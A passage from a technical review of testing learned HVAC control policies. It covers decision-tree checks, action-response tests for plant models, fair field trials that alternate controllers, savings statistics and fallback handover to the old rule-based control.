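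A decision tree fitted to a learned policy can also perform far worse than the policy itself. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, an earlier study from the same Darmstadt group as the SHAP work, Stobert, Ranzau and colleagues simulated a factory's heating and cooling supply. They first fitted trees to the hand-written rules and recovered the rules correctly. When they fitted trees to a learned policy, trees limited to ten levels cost nine to ten times as much to run as the policy, measured by the reward, and fully grown trees cost about six times as much.

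| Study | Result measured | Baseline | Network | Tree | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Park | Electricity, kWh | 14,440 | 9,836 | 10,229 | 91% |
| Razzano and colleagues | Electricity, kWh | 1,146 | 938 | 967 | 86% |
| Butt and colleagues | Gain over existing control | €0 | €568 | €29 | 5% |
| Stobert and colleagues, fully grown, one tree per machine | Cost, units | 31,648 | 25,322 | 147,891 | None |

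Fully grown trees reproduce nearly every decision in their training records, so the last row is a clear case of high fidelity with poor performance. Separate trees fitted to each month matched the policy's cost of 2,612 units in August of the training year. In August of the following year, the policy cost 2,400 units and the trees cost 29,783, because the trees had memorised the training August without capturing the policy's strategy.

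### Checking every path through a tree

A program can check all of a decision tree, even one too large for a person to read. In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) developed such a check for policies that choose a room's temperature setpoint. They started with a controller that used a learned model of the building and a random search, and could choose quite different setpoints in the same conditions. They then fitted a tree to the controller's most frequent choice in each situation.

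Three safety criteria apply during occupied hours. If the room is warmer than the comfort range, the setpoint must be below the current temperature. If the room is colder than the range, the setpoint must be above the current temperature. If the room is within the range, the probability that it stays there must meet a threshold chosen by the building manager.

A program can check the criteria for uncomfortable rooms exactly. A single path leads from the top of the tree to each leaf, and the thresholds along it define when the tree uses that leaf. Suppose a path requires an indoor temperature of at most 19°C and an outdoor temperature above 5°C, and ends in a setpoint of 17°C. With a winter comfort range of 20 to 23.5°C, every room that reaches this leaf is too cold, but the tree would give a room at 18°C a setpoint below its current temperature. The leaf therefore fails the check, and the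 program replaces its setpoint with the middle of the comfort range, about 22°C. An and colleagues acknowledge that this correction may overshoot.

The algorithm as printed checks a leaf only if its whole range lies outside the comfort range. It would skip a leaf that covers 18 to 21°C, although some rooms that reach that leaf are too cold. Anyone reusing the method should first split such leaves at the comfort limit.

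An and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 463 m² building in January. The tree for Pittsburgh had 599 leaves and needed no corrections. The tree for Tucson had 1,646 leaves, and the program corrected 88 of them, all for rooms that were too cold. Over the month, the trees saved 150 kWh in Pittsburgh and 72 kWh in Tucson relative to the default controller, while another recent learning controller saved 130 and 33 kWh. Nobody is likely to read 1,646 rules, so the benefit of this tree is that a program can verify it.

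The criterion for comfortable rooms is harder to check because it depends on the room's future temperature. An and colleagues drew conditions from historical data, added a little noise, and used the learned model to predict the room's temperature one step ahead. The predicted temperature stayed in the comfort range in 94.6% of cases in Pittsburgh and 95.1% in Tucson.

They argue that looking one step ahead is equivalent to looking any number of steps ahead. But many starting conditions can lead to the same later failure, so the share of conditions that end in failure may change with the number of steps. The 94.6% figure is therefore not the chance of a comfortable day. If each 15-minute step independently had that chance of staying comfortable, a ten-hour day would have only an 11% chance of staying comfortable throughout. The true figure is probably higher because real failures tend to cluster.

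The percentages also depend on the accuracy of the learned model, but the exact checks do not. A policy trained on the Swiss model that got cooling backwards might choose a setpoint above the current temperature in an overheated room, and the program would correct it regardless of the model's predictions. For a chiller plant, similar criteria could forbid a condenser water target below the wet-bulb temperature. These checks still assume the sensor readings are correct, and they do not show that a permitted setting saves energy.

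### Whether an explained policy is a trustworthy one

Explaining a learned policy can show how it makes decisions, but not how much it saves, because the saving also depends on the building. Researchers still often present explanations as a reason to trust a policy. Stobert and colleagues, for example, write that SHAP showed their cooling policy's decisions to be physically meaningful.

The fan controller from Guo, Fu and colleagues was trained on a model that underestimated the room's temperature at low fan speeds. A tree fitted to that controller might contain the rule "if the room is below 25°C, run the fan at 20% speed". This rule could be clear, match the policy perfectly and lose no performance in the model, but still let the real room overheat. A probabilistic check that used the same model would not detect the overheating, because the model wrongly predicts that the room stays comfortable.

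Once a rule is readable, engineers can often spot an error in its direction. Few would accept "if the room is above 25°C, turn the cooling off", and finding that rule in a tree is much quicker than discovering the problem in summer. Errors of size are harder to see, because running a fan slowly in a mild room looks like a normal way to save energy. In the simulated data centre where the coldest setpoint was always best, the whole policy fits in one short rule, but the rule doesn't show whether real servers use that much less power in colder air. BCOOLER's 47°F setpoint is just as readable, and it would look the same whichever thermometer was wrong.

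A readable rule is therefore most useful for deciding what to measure. An operator can test the fan rule by running the fan at 20% for an hour on a warm afternoon and watching the thermometer, which is far less work than testing the whole policy.

An auditor can also easily find a physical explanation for an effect after seeing it. In the factory, warm return water made the chiller less likely to start, which heat flow through the exchanger explains. If warm water had made the chiller more likely to start, the auditor would have explained that by the extra heat to remove. To guard against this, an auditor can write down the expected direction of each important effect before computing the attributions, then investigate any that differ.

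A tree can also leave out the behaviour that prompted the audit. For example, a policy might pre-cool a building for four hours before dawn on five very hot days a year. With half-hour steps, that is 40 of the year's 17,520 records. A tree that never pre-cools could still match the policy 99.8% of the time, and Cho and Park's minimum of 100 records per leaf would prevent a tree from giving those 40 their own leaf. In the Turin study, the rule for the warmest water, 14°C, came from the network's behaviour but never applied when the trees ran the building. The Darmstadt group found that a standard pruning method removed the switching of machines from the strategy.

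To understand one odd action, an auditor should therefore fit a small tree to that action alone, giving the rare records more weight. If each of the 40 pre-cooling records counts 437 times, together they weigh as much as all the others, and a tree that never predicts pre-cooling has a weighted error of 50%. The resulting rules show when the policy pre-cools. If the main condition is a forecast that the afternoon will be too hot for outdoor air to cool the building, the rule is consistent with the physics of pre-cooling. The policy has probably learned a coincidence in its training data if the main condition is the day of the month.

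## Testing the model's predictions before handing over control

An early version of BCOOLER's model predicted the plant's energy use well, but its predictions often stayed the same when Luo and colleagues changed the settings in its input. In those cases, the model relied entirely on the weather, the load and other readings. A program that chooses settings by their predicted power use can't choose between 100,000 candidates if they all get the same prediction. The developers needed a way to find this fault before the program took control.

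### Why a good forecast can ignore the controls

Suppose that plant power depends on the weather, the load and one setting, and that each degree of the setting changes the power by $\beta$. If a model ignores the setting but otherwise has a typical error of $\sigma$, its typical error on logged data is

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \beta^2 v},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the setting among logged moments with the same weather and load. Let $\sigma$ be 10 kW and $\beta$ 6 kW per °F. If the rules let the setting stray by only about 0.2°F, the error is 10.07 kW instead of 10, which nobody would notice. But BCOOLER could set a chiller anywhere from 40 to 52°F, and across that range the model would miss a difference of 72 kW.

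The variance $v$ can also be zero for a setting that changes every day. If the rules always start a second pump at 500 tons, the log never contains both one-pump and two-pump operation at the same load. A model can then attribute the second pump's power to the load and still forecast accurately.

In *ThermoForce*, Wang (2026) separately measured how accurately models forecast room temperature and how accurately they predict the effect of changing the thermostat schedule. Wang ran pairs of EnergyPlus simulations that differed only in that schedule, so the difference between the two room temperatures was the true effect of the change. In Chicago's heating season, a simple physical model fitted to ordinary operation had the lowest forecast error (0.76°C), but its error on the effect of a change was 1.36°C. Wang's own model had a slightly higher forecast error (0.82°C) but an error of only 0.75°C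 on the effect.

In Phoenix, the simple model got the direction of cooling's effect right only 1% of the time. Wang takes this to mean that the model predicted cooling would warm the room. But its error on the effect was 0.640°C, the same as if it had predicted no effect, so the predicted warming must have been tiny. Cooling had almost no effect on the model's predictions, much as with BCOOLER's model. The model also forecast poorly in Phoenix, so Chicago is the better example of a model that forecasts well but predicts the effects of the controls poorly.

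More data of the same kind may not help. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026), a model of a simulated vehicle had plenty of training data near an obstacle, but the steering there varied little, and the model underestimated the effect of steering differently. For buildings, *Very Exciting* (2026) compares models trained on ordinary operation with models trained on data collected while the equipment's inputs were deliberately varied. For the first kind, the average error in ordinary operation differed from the error under a predictive controller by 1.07 to 3.50°C, depending on the building. For the second kind, the difference was at most 0.04°C.

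### Changing one setting at a time

Luo and colleagues tested the model's response to actions with what they called unit tests, a software term for tests that each check one small part of a program. In one test, they took a logged state in which the chillers had a setpoint of 42°F and moved the setpoint up or down by 0.5°F, leaving every other input unchanged. They then compared the change in forecast energy use with the change they expected.

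The expected changes came from HVAC experts and the plant's own data. For the energy wasted by running too many chillers at low load, for example, the developers estimated the size of the effect by comparing logged hours with similar conditions. They ended up with a few dozen such relationships, and the program generated so many tests from them that nobody could look at each one. The developers therefore combined the tests into a single score:

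$$M = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\frac{\bigl|\hat\Delta_{d,r} - \Delta_{d,r}\bigr|}{n_r}.$$

Here $R$ is the set of relationships and $D$ the set of logged states. $\hat\Delta_{d,r}$ is the change the model predicts, and $\Delta_{d,r}$ is the expected change. Luo and colleagues label the expected change "actual", although nobody had made that change on the plant in that state. Dividing by $n_r$ puts kilowatts, degrees and gallons on a common scale. For most relationships, $n_r$ was the standard deviation of the expected trend. For energy use, the developers chose a constant by hand because most of the variation came from the weather.

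An invented example with three relationships and one logged state shows how the score works:

| Change | Expected | Model's prediction | $n_r$ | Model's error | Error if it ignored actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller setpoint up 0.5°F | −3 kW | −2 kW | 10 kW | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| One more condenser water pump | +25 kW | +5 kW | 10 kW | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Flow setpoint up 200 gallons a minute | +200 | +190 | 100 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
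| Average | | | | 0.73 | 1.60 |

The model's average error score is less than half that of a model that ignores the control actions, but it underestimates the power of an extra pump by 20 kW. If the program recommends more pumps, an auditor should look at the pump test rather than the average score. The average also depends on the constant chosen for energy. Using 5 kW instead of 10 kW would change the model's score to 1.43, so the score is useful for ranking models on the same tests but means little by itself.

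This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. The developers accepted some models with higher ordinary prediction error because those models responded better to the control actions.

The tests measure the size of a response as well as its direction, which is stricter than much of the literature requires. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls checking direction only a minimal requirement, and describes a model that passed this check with no violations but still responded unrealistically. The review *Physics-informed machine learning for building performance simulation* (2025) recommends also checking the speed of the response. A model that predicted a room would cool fully in five minutes would pass a test of direction, but a controller that relied on it would start cooling too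 late.

### Making the model use its actions

Once they could measure the problem, Luo and colleagues reduced the number of inputs. They started with the few actions that directly affected each prediction, then added a handful of important sensor readings. A model given many sensor readings can often forecast the next 15 minutes from those alone. For example, the plant's current power is a good guide to its power ten minutes later, regardless of the settings.

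Removing an input can cause the model to attribute that input's effect to another one. The rules run more pumps at high load, so a model that does not receive the load may attribute power use to the pumps when the load caused it. Exploration reduces this risk because it makes the settings depend less on the load.

The second remedy was to divide the network into submodels, each with its own inputs. Predicting water flow requires little more than the flow setpoint and a few readings near the pump, while predicting energy use requires almost every action. The divided network matched the expected responses much better than the original.

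Even then, the model did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power. To solve this, the developers dropped the data collected under the old rules, in which the settings moved together, and trained only on data collected under BCOOLER's control.

A large amount of uninformative data can hide an effect. As a rough example, suppose that ignoring the pumps adds a typical error of 12.5 kW in the exploratory data and none in the old data, and that other errors are 10 kW in both. On the exploratory data alone, learning about the pumps reduces the total error from 16.0 to 10 kW. If ten old records accompany each new one, it reduces the error only from 10.7 to 10 kW, so the training signal for the effect is much weaker.

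The same difficulty can arise when a policy learns from a simulator. In the Brisbane study, Zhao and colleagues found that the part of the hourly cost a controller could influence was typically 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the total, which depended mainly on the building's load. They therefore subtracted the cost of a reference controller facing the same load and weather. The subtraction does not change which policy is best, but the policy for the condenser water plant could not learn without it.

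BCOOLER took weeks to gather its exploratory data, but a simpler model may need less time. Wang's model learned the effect of heating and cooling from one to three days of deliberate changes. However, the best version of the method compares two runs under the same weather, which isn't possible in a real building.

### Whether the tests reject correct surprises

These tests are somewhat circular. A learning controller is meant to find what the experts missed, but the developers deploy the model whose predictions best match the experts' judgment. They could therefore reject a model because it has correctly learned something the experts find surprising.

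In the developers' defence, these tests would rarely reject a surprising strategy, because each covers a single relationship known from physics or data, and surprising strategies usually combine several. Engineers already know that faster tower fans use more power and that colder condenser water reduces the chiller's power use. BCOOLER's contribution was to balance the two under changing conditions. The tests would not have rejected its 47°F chiller setpoint either, because they compare changes. Raising the setpoint by one degree raises the supply reading by one degree, whether or not the sensors have a constant 2°F offset. For the same reason, the tests could not show which sensor was wrong.

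The defence is weaker for tests of energy use, because BCOOLER's model predicted only the plant's total power, which combines several relationships. In one of the Brisbane plants, warmer chilled water did not save energy at high load, contrary to standard advice, because the extra pumping used more energy than the chiller saved. A test based on that advice would have penalised a model that had learned the plant's behaviour correctly.

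*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a digital twin, a simulator calibrated to a real data centre. A policy that controlled only the air handlers saved 3.08% of the cooling energy. One that also controlled the chilled water saved 4.09%. It consistently made the water colder than the ordinary rules did, and the chillers used more power while the pumps used less.

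Developers can avoid this problem by predicting the power of the chillers, pumps and fans separately and testing each prediction. Experts would then only need to agree that colder chilled water raises chiller power and lowers pump power, which is uncontroversial, and developers could use the model to estimate which effect is larger.

Separate predictions do not help if the expected value is wrong. Some of BCOOLER's expected values came from data collected under the old rules, when many settings hardly changed. If the number of pumps always followed the load, an analyst could make the same mistake as the model, and the expected value would match the model's prediction. Expected values from a manufacturer's pump curve or a deliberate experiment are more independent.

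A model can also pass every test that changes one setting at a time and still be wrong about combinations. Suppose starting a second chiller saves 40 kW and starting another tower saves 15 kW, but doing both saves only 45 kW because each reduces the benefit of the other. A model that adds the two effects would predict a saving of 55 kW. Testing settings in pairs would expose the error, but twelve settings make 66 pairs, and experts have clear expectations for far fewer than that.

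Finally, the developers chose the model's inputs partly to improve its test score. A model can fit the tested relationships but be poor at others, so it is sensible to hold back some tests until the design is finished. A failed test is worth investigating if the model's answer has a plausible physical explanation. Averaging the test results helps a little, because one disagreement among a few dozen relationships does not necessarily keep a model out of service.

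### Policies trained in a simulator

Developers can apply the same tests to a simulator by changing one input and checking the response. Zhao and colleagues had good reason to do so because some internal thresholds in their exported plant models did not update when an input changed. On one occasion, the chillers stayed off and the standing water warmed beyond the model's valid range.

The policy also needs its own tests. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their policies in the same twin they had used for training. The twin matched logged total cooling power to within 1.9% on average and pump power to within 2.9%. These errors may largely cancel when comparing two policies, but the advantage of colder water was only about one percentage point and depended on how the pumps respond to it. Matching logged data does not establish that the twin models this response correctly, and another run in the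 same twin would repeat any error in the response.

One alternative is to alter the simulated building. Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy on a single simulated zone and another on zones with many different properties. They tested both in the original zone and in one that behaved differently. Their percentages imply these costs, which include energy, discomfort and a penalty for pushing the equipment to its limits:

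| Controller | Original zone | Altered zone |
|---|---|---|
| Constant setpoint | 100 | 100 |
| Policy trained on one zone | 27 | 82 |
| Policy trained on varied zones | 30 | 40 |

The first policy looked slightly better until the building changed, when it lost most of its advantage over a constant setpoint. Its original saving would be a poor forecast for a real building that differed from the simulated one, whether the policy had exploited a simulator error or learned to control one particular zone. The comparison covers only one altered zone, so the drop could be much larger or smaller in another.

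Manjavacas and colleagues altered the house in their pilot study before moving on to a real one. They tested versions with up to three times the air leakage, windows that lost up to four times as much heat, and walls that conducted 10 to 20% more heat. The average comfort violation stayed near 0.1°C in most versions and reached about 0.5°C in the worst. Energy use rose in every version, as it would under almost any controller. Running an ordinary controller in the same altered houses would have shown whether the policy still saved energy.

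Such tests cover only the differences that someone thinks to include. In the occupied house, moisture from showers spread through open bathroom doors and changed the humidity readings in ways the simulator had not reproduced. Manjavacas and colleagues had to add this effect to the simulator.

A second simulator can expose errors that the developers did not think to test for. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) reports a test in which a controller that plans with a simple thermal model was moved to an office in BOPTEST, with only its connection to the building rewritten. One version of the controller estimated heat loss from the floor plan and never updated the estimate, which was roughly three to four times too high for the outer zones. In a typical heating period, this version used 39% more energy than the full version and caused 2.5 times the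 discomfort.

The comparison only works if the two simulators differ in their physics. Zhao and colleagues trained their pre-cooling policy in a Python model and replayed it in a Modelica model with the same equations. The room temperatures agreed to within 0.04°C, which is good evidence against a programming mistake but can't rule out an error in the equations they share.

A developer can test the suspicious behaviour by itself with a scripted policy, a few fixed rules that copy the behaviour and run in place of the learned policy. In the pre-cooling case, Zhao and colleagues' hand-tuned rule followed the same strategy as the learned policy and saved about twice as much, so the saving did not require a neural network or any hidden pattern in its decisions. In the Mountain View office, Li and Zhang's constant minimum settings did as well as the best trained policy. The remaining question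 was whether the building really needed so little heat.

Scripts can also show how much of a saving comes from the odd behaviour. Suppose the existing rules use 1,000 kWh a day and a learned policy uses 920. If adding only the policy's dawn cooling to the rules lowers their use to 970 kWh, and removing the dawn cooling from the policy raises its use to 945, then the dawn cooling accounts for 25 to 30 of the 80 kWh saved. The rest must come from something else the policy does.

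A script is also easier to test in a second simulator than the learned policy is. The policy may need dozens of inputs that the second simulator doesn't supply, but a script such as "run the fan from five o'clock if the forecast is above 30°C" will run in almost any simulator. If the script saves energy in one simulator and wastes it in another, the developers can check whether the simulators differ in how the building stores cold or how much power the fan uses. If the script saves nothing in the original simulator, the result is harder to interpret, because the policy may have depended on timing that the script copied badly.

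## Live trials, measured savings and fallback control

A policy can pass every test in a simulator and still save no energy in the building. Only a trial on the real plant can show whether it does. Meters alone can't measure the savings, because nobody can meter what the old controller would have used over the same hours.

### Making a fair comparison

Suppose a plant's hours are either mild or hot. Under the old rules, the plant draws an average of 200 kW in mild hours and 500 kW in hot ones. Under a new controller, it draws 180 and 485 kW. The owner runs the old rules in July, when 70% of the hours are hot, and the new controller in October, when 30% are. Average power falls from 410 to 272 kW, an apparent saving of 34%. If both had run through the same mix of hours, half mild and half hot, the saving would have been 5%.

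Alternating the controllers day by day gives both of them similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller also runs every other Monday, and neither runs on all the quiet weekend days. Some differences remain by chance, for instance if the same controller runs on the two hottest days. Analysts can reduce these differences by comparing only hours with similar weather and load.

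The reported saving also depends on how the results are averaged. If a new controller saves 10% in mild hours and 3% in hot ones, the average of the two percentages is 6.5%. But the plant's total energy use could fall by only 5%, because it uses less energy in mild hours to begin with.

Alternating between controllers can produce a false saving in buildings that store heat. Suppose a house needs 300 kWh of heat a day under either controller. The new controller runs for a day and lets the floor cool slightly, which releases 15 kWh of stored heat. The old controller runs the next day and puts that heat back. The meters read 285 and 315 kWh, an apparent saving of 9.5% when the true saving is zero. Testers can avoid this error by discarding the data after each handover until the stored heat has settled.

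### BCOOLER's two trials

Luo and colleagues alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rules for three months at each site, while the weather was changing between warm and cool. They discarded the two hours after every handover, grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and load, and compared the controllers within each group. Then they averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other.

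Two hours is probably long enough for the water in the pipes to settle but not for the heat in the walls. Matching hours by load reduces the resulting bias. If BCOOLER left the building warmer, the load was higher the next day under rule-based control, and the analysis compared those hours with high-load hours under BCOOLER.

BCOOLER's percentage savings were largest in cool weather and at low load, but it still used less energy than the rule-based controls when temperature and load were both high. Luo and colleagues do not say whether they averaged percentages or kilowatts. If they averaged percentages, the plants' total energy use probably fell by somewhat less than the reported 9% and 13%.

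They also give no confidence intervals. As a rough guide, suppose that daily energy use still varied by 10% after the matching. With 45 days for each controller, the standard error of the saving would be

$$10\% \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{45}} = 2.1 \text{ percentage points},$$

so a measured saving of 9% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 13%. On that assumption both savings are very likely real, but the difference between the sites could be chance. A one-week trial would have an interval of about 15 points either way, too wide to detect savings of this size.

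BCOOLER kept future readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. That rate doesn't show how far or for how long readings were out of range. Luo and colleagues infer from it that occupants were as comfortable as before, but they give no data on room temperatures or complaints.

The measured saving grew over the trial. The developers suggest that BCOOLER learned from more data, that they fixed software faults, or that autumn weather left more room for improvement. All three happened at once, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Testing BCOOLER's parts separately would have required a long run of each version, because the weather and equipment performance were also changing.

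The trials therefore can't show which strategy produced the saving. The 9% and 13% figures combine the effect of colder condenser water with the effects of every other change in pumps, flows and temperatures, including changes nobody noticed. The trials also don't cover a whole year, although Luo and colleagues argue that the varied weather makes the results likely to generalise.

### A trial of one strategy

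To measure the effect of colder condenser water alone, engineers could keep the old rules for everything else. The rules would also choose the condenser water setpoint in half of the periods, and a frozen copy of BCOOLER's model would choose it in the rest. The copy would be frozen because daily retraining would slightly change the controller each day. A coin toss would decide the order within each pair of periods, so that the schedule could not line up with a pattern in the building's use.

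A smaller expected saving requires a longer trial. With the same 10% variation, measuring a saving to within 3 percentage points takes about 85 periods of each kind. With one-day periods, the trial takes nearly six months. But the condenser water loop stores little heat, so the periods could last four hours, with the first half hour discarded. If four-hour periods vary no more than days do, and vary independently, the trial takes four weeks.

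Separate meters on the chillers, tower fans and pumps would help test both the size of the saving and the explanation for it. If colder water is responsible, chiller power should fall by more than fan power rises. If total power falls but chiller power does not, the saving has some other cause.

The savings from colder water may also be larger or smaller when BCOOLER controls the pumps too. Comparing unrestricted BCOOLER with a version that only holds the condenser water at its old setpoint would show how much the colder water adds to the savings from BCOOLER's other changes.

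Trials of dawn cooling need a different schedule because the extra energy use comes hours before the saving. Each period has to last at least a day, with the switch between controllers in the evening. If a policy pre-cools on only five days a year, no trial of reasonable length can measure the saving, so the strategy has to be justified by physics and a few measurements of how well the building stays cool.

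### How other field trials compare

Trials as careful as BCOOLER's are unusual. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers describing 206 tests in real buildings. They found that 71% of the tests estimated savings with methods that may be unreliable.

The reviewers kept only tests that compared the new controller with measurements rather than a simulated baseline, covered all or a large part of a building, and lasted at least seven days. In commercial buildings, tests of a few rooms or floors reported average energy savings of 27%, compared with 13% for whole buildings. In homes, tests shorter than a week reported average cost savings of 57%, compared with 22% for longer ones. The reviewers suspect that stored heat inflates the savings in short tests, because the new controller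 starts with a warm building and lets it cool, and the test ends before the cost of reheating is counted.

The remaining tests, weighted by duration, averaged energy savings of 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings, and cost savings of 16% and 13% respectively. BCOOLER's results are therefore unremarkable in size, which makes them easier to believe. The averages mostly reflect model predictive control, since only about 14 of the 104 papers tested reinforcement learning. Only 9% of the papers gave confidence intervals.

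In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher explain why testing a controller in only part of a building can inflate its measured savings. They simulated five cold days in an Indiana building where a new controller ran a quarter of the floor area. Heating that quarter cost $8.34 instead of $10.17, an apparent saving of 18%. But its cooler rooms drew heat through the inner walls, which added $1.21 to the cost of heating the rest of the building. The whole building therefore saved $0.62 out of $40.66, or 1.5%.

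When energy prices change slowly, the ratio of apparent to true savings is

$$1 + \frac{\alpha_{\text{in}}}{\alpha_{\text{out}}},$$

where $\alpha_{\text{in}}$ is the heat that flows to the neighbouring rooms for each degree of temperature difference and $\alpha_{\text{out}}$ is the same for the outdoors. In the example the inner walls let through twice as much heat as the outer ones, so the apparent saving is about three times the true one. For a room with no outer wall, the whole saving is an illusion.

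### Two controllers in one house

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested both methods in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana for about a month each. Both controllers adjusted the heat pump's thermostat every hour. The table shows savings relative to ordinary operation, with 95% confidence intervals.

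| Adjustment | Reinforcement learning | Model predictive control |
|---|---|---|
| For outdoor temperature | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4%) | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%) |
| For the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9%) | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2%) |

The intervals overlap widely, and the difference between the methods is not statistically significant under either adjustment. Adjusting for indoor temperature, which removes the saving that came from keeping the house cooler, cuts the learning controller's saving by more than half. The house averaged 19.9°C under ordinary operation, 19.1°C under model predictive control and 18.3°C under the learning controller. The occupants reported discomfort three times during the learning controller's month.

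The timing also weakens the comparison, because model predictive control alternated with ordinary operation in the winter of 2022–23, while the learning controller ran in early 2025. Any change in the house, the heat pump or the family's habits in between could make the learning controller look better or worse. The controllers also treated comfort differently. The predictive controller reset its discomfort weight every 12 hours to keep the forecast share of dissatisfied people below 10%, while the learning controller used a constant weight in its reward. Liebeskind and colleagues cite this trial among the comparisons that don't separate the effect of the control method from the effect of how it handles comfort.

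The mismatch between the thermostat's sensor and the one in the return duct made the learning policy look more successful. Mulayim and colleagues report that the thermostat often stopped the heating early, so the house used less energy than the policy had predicted.

### Underfloor heating in Madrid

Manjavacas and colleagues ran their learned policy in an occupied house in Madrid from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Every half hour it set the heat pump's water temperature and opened or closed the valves of the floor circuits. The policy did not keep learning in the house, but the developers had retrained it in the simulator after finding that two of its inputs had no sensor in the real house and that the values of others differed from those in the simulator.

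The rooms mostly stayed within the ranges the occupants had chosen, apart from brief peaks of less than 1°C above the limit in a bathroom and dressing area. Temperatures in other rooms often approached the upper limit, even with the valves closed. The developers attribute this to spring sunshine, which the simulator had not reproduced accurately. A heating system cannot remove heat, so the policy could have helped only by heating less beforehand.

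Nobody ran a conventional controller for comparison during those 13 days, so the trial does not show whether the policy saved energy. Manjavacas and colleagues write that they validated the savings in simulation, but their published simulations compare learning algorithms with one another, not with a conventional controller. The good temperature control is also hard to attribute to the policy, because the weather was mild, most valves were open most of the time, and the water temperature stayed near 34°C. Ordinary room thermostats with water at a constant 34°C might have done as well.

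The team had good reason not to alternate between controllers, because a heated floor responds slowly and frequent switching would have biased the results and might have made the family uncomfortable. Suppose the effect of the previous controller fades with a time constant of two days. Then 37% of it remains after two days, 14% after four and 5% after six, so splitting 13 days between two controllers would have left hardly any usable data. Over a four-month heating season, however, each controller could have four two-week blocks, with the first four days of each discarded. The team plans longer comparisons in future winters.

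### Handing over in stages

Before a policy controls anything, its developers can log what it would do while the old rules run the plant. The log shows missing data, forbidden settings and recommendations that swing back and forth. Developers cannot measure savings from it, because the plant never carries out the recommendations. Engineers can check the policy's forecasts only when the rules choose nearly the same settings.

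An operator can then approve recommendations one at a time, as operators did with Google's advisory system from 2016. This stops obviously dangerous settings, but it suits infrequent decisions better than BCOOLER's 288 a day. If operators reject whatever surprises them, the trial measures only the savings from unsurprising recommendations.

Once the policy acts alone, narrow limits can contain its mistakes. At first, it might be allowed to set the condenser water temperature only within 2°F of the old setpoint, and the range could widen after some uneventful weeks. Narrow limits also make savings harder to measure. In the earlier example with a 500 kW chiller, even 4°F colder water cut the plant's power by only about 1%, a saving that would take years of alternating days to measure. Uneventful weeks at this stage are evidence that the policy is harmless, but they don't show whether it saves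 energy.

Luo and colleagues kept the old rules in control until an operator switched on BCOOLER's recommendations. The system automatically returned control to the rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or produced no permitted action. The developers and Trane could each switch it off too. Trane then had to switch it back on by hand, so a faulty policy could not keep regaining control.

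A fallback works only if it can detect the problem and act in time. It will not detect water that is too warm if it relies on a sensor that reads low, and it may fail together with the policy if it depends on the internet. In the Madrid house, the valve relays sometimes lost their Wi-Fi connection, and a valve could then stay in the wrong position until the next half-hourly decision. The switch back to the old rules should therefore be located in the building, as BCOOLER's was. Mulayim and colleagues add that a learning controller should check that the thermostat received each command, because otherwise it learns from actions that never happened.

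Estimates of savings should include the time spent in fallback. Communication or measurement failures interrupted the Indiana learning controller five times, for about seven days in total, and the analysis used only the 23 days on which the controller ran for at least 20 hours. If it saved 20.9% on those days and nothing on seven others, it saved about 16% over the 30 days.

After a successful trial, the owner can keep running the old rules one day in ten. This gives up a tenth of the saving, but it shows whether the saving persists as equipment ages and confirms that the old rules still work as a fallback.

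### Whether an unexplained policy should run

If a policy saved 9% in a fair trial and nobody could explain how, some people would let it run with a fallback, and others would first require rules that an engineer can check.

The argument for running the policy is that the owner wants lower energy use in a comfortable building, and a trial measures energy use directly and can measure comfort too. An explanation is a weaker guide because a clear and plausible rule can still rest on a wrong model. The existing rules are also unproven, and at BCOOLER's sites they broke the limits about as often as BCOOLER did. Waiting also costs money, since a 9% saving at a plant that averages 400 kW is 36 kW, or about $38,000 a year at 12 cents per kWh.

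The Indiana house partly supports this view. The learning controller's model drifted until it implied that sunshine cools the house. It also learned a weight of zero on the heat pump's power, which the researchers could not clearly explain. Anyone who insisted on a physically sensible model would have rejected this one, yet the controller saved energy. It also made the occupants cold, which they noticed and reported without needing to understand the model.

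A trial covers only the conditions that occurred during it, which is an argument for rules that can be checked. In *LC-Opt*, a simulated test bed for liquid-cooled data centres, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) argue that learned policies are of limited use where safety is critical because they are hard to interpret. They convert policies into decision trees, and also into language models that describe their actions in words. The trees are the stronger safeguard, because a program can check every path through a tree, while a description in words may not match what the policy does.

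Rules that people can check can still keep much of the saving. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) describes how engineers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California programmed simple schedules that imitate model predictive control. The schedules achieved much of its energy saving with far less complexity, and staff can adjust them themselves when the building changes. But some decision trees lose nearly all the advantage of the policy they imitate, so requiring a tree can mean giving up the saving.

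A short trial can easily miss rare failures. If a policy fails on one random day a year, a trial that runs it for 45 days has an 88% chance of missing the failure. Rarer failures are even more likely to be missed. Suppose one failure costs $200,000 and the policy saves $38,000 a year. Running the policy is worthwhile if it fails once in ten years but not if it fails once in four. A 45-day trial would see no failure 99% of the time in the first case and 97% of the time in the second, so a clean result barely distinguishes them. A fallback helps if it can step in before the damage is done, because it then reduces the cost of a failure, though not the frequency.

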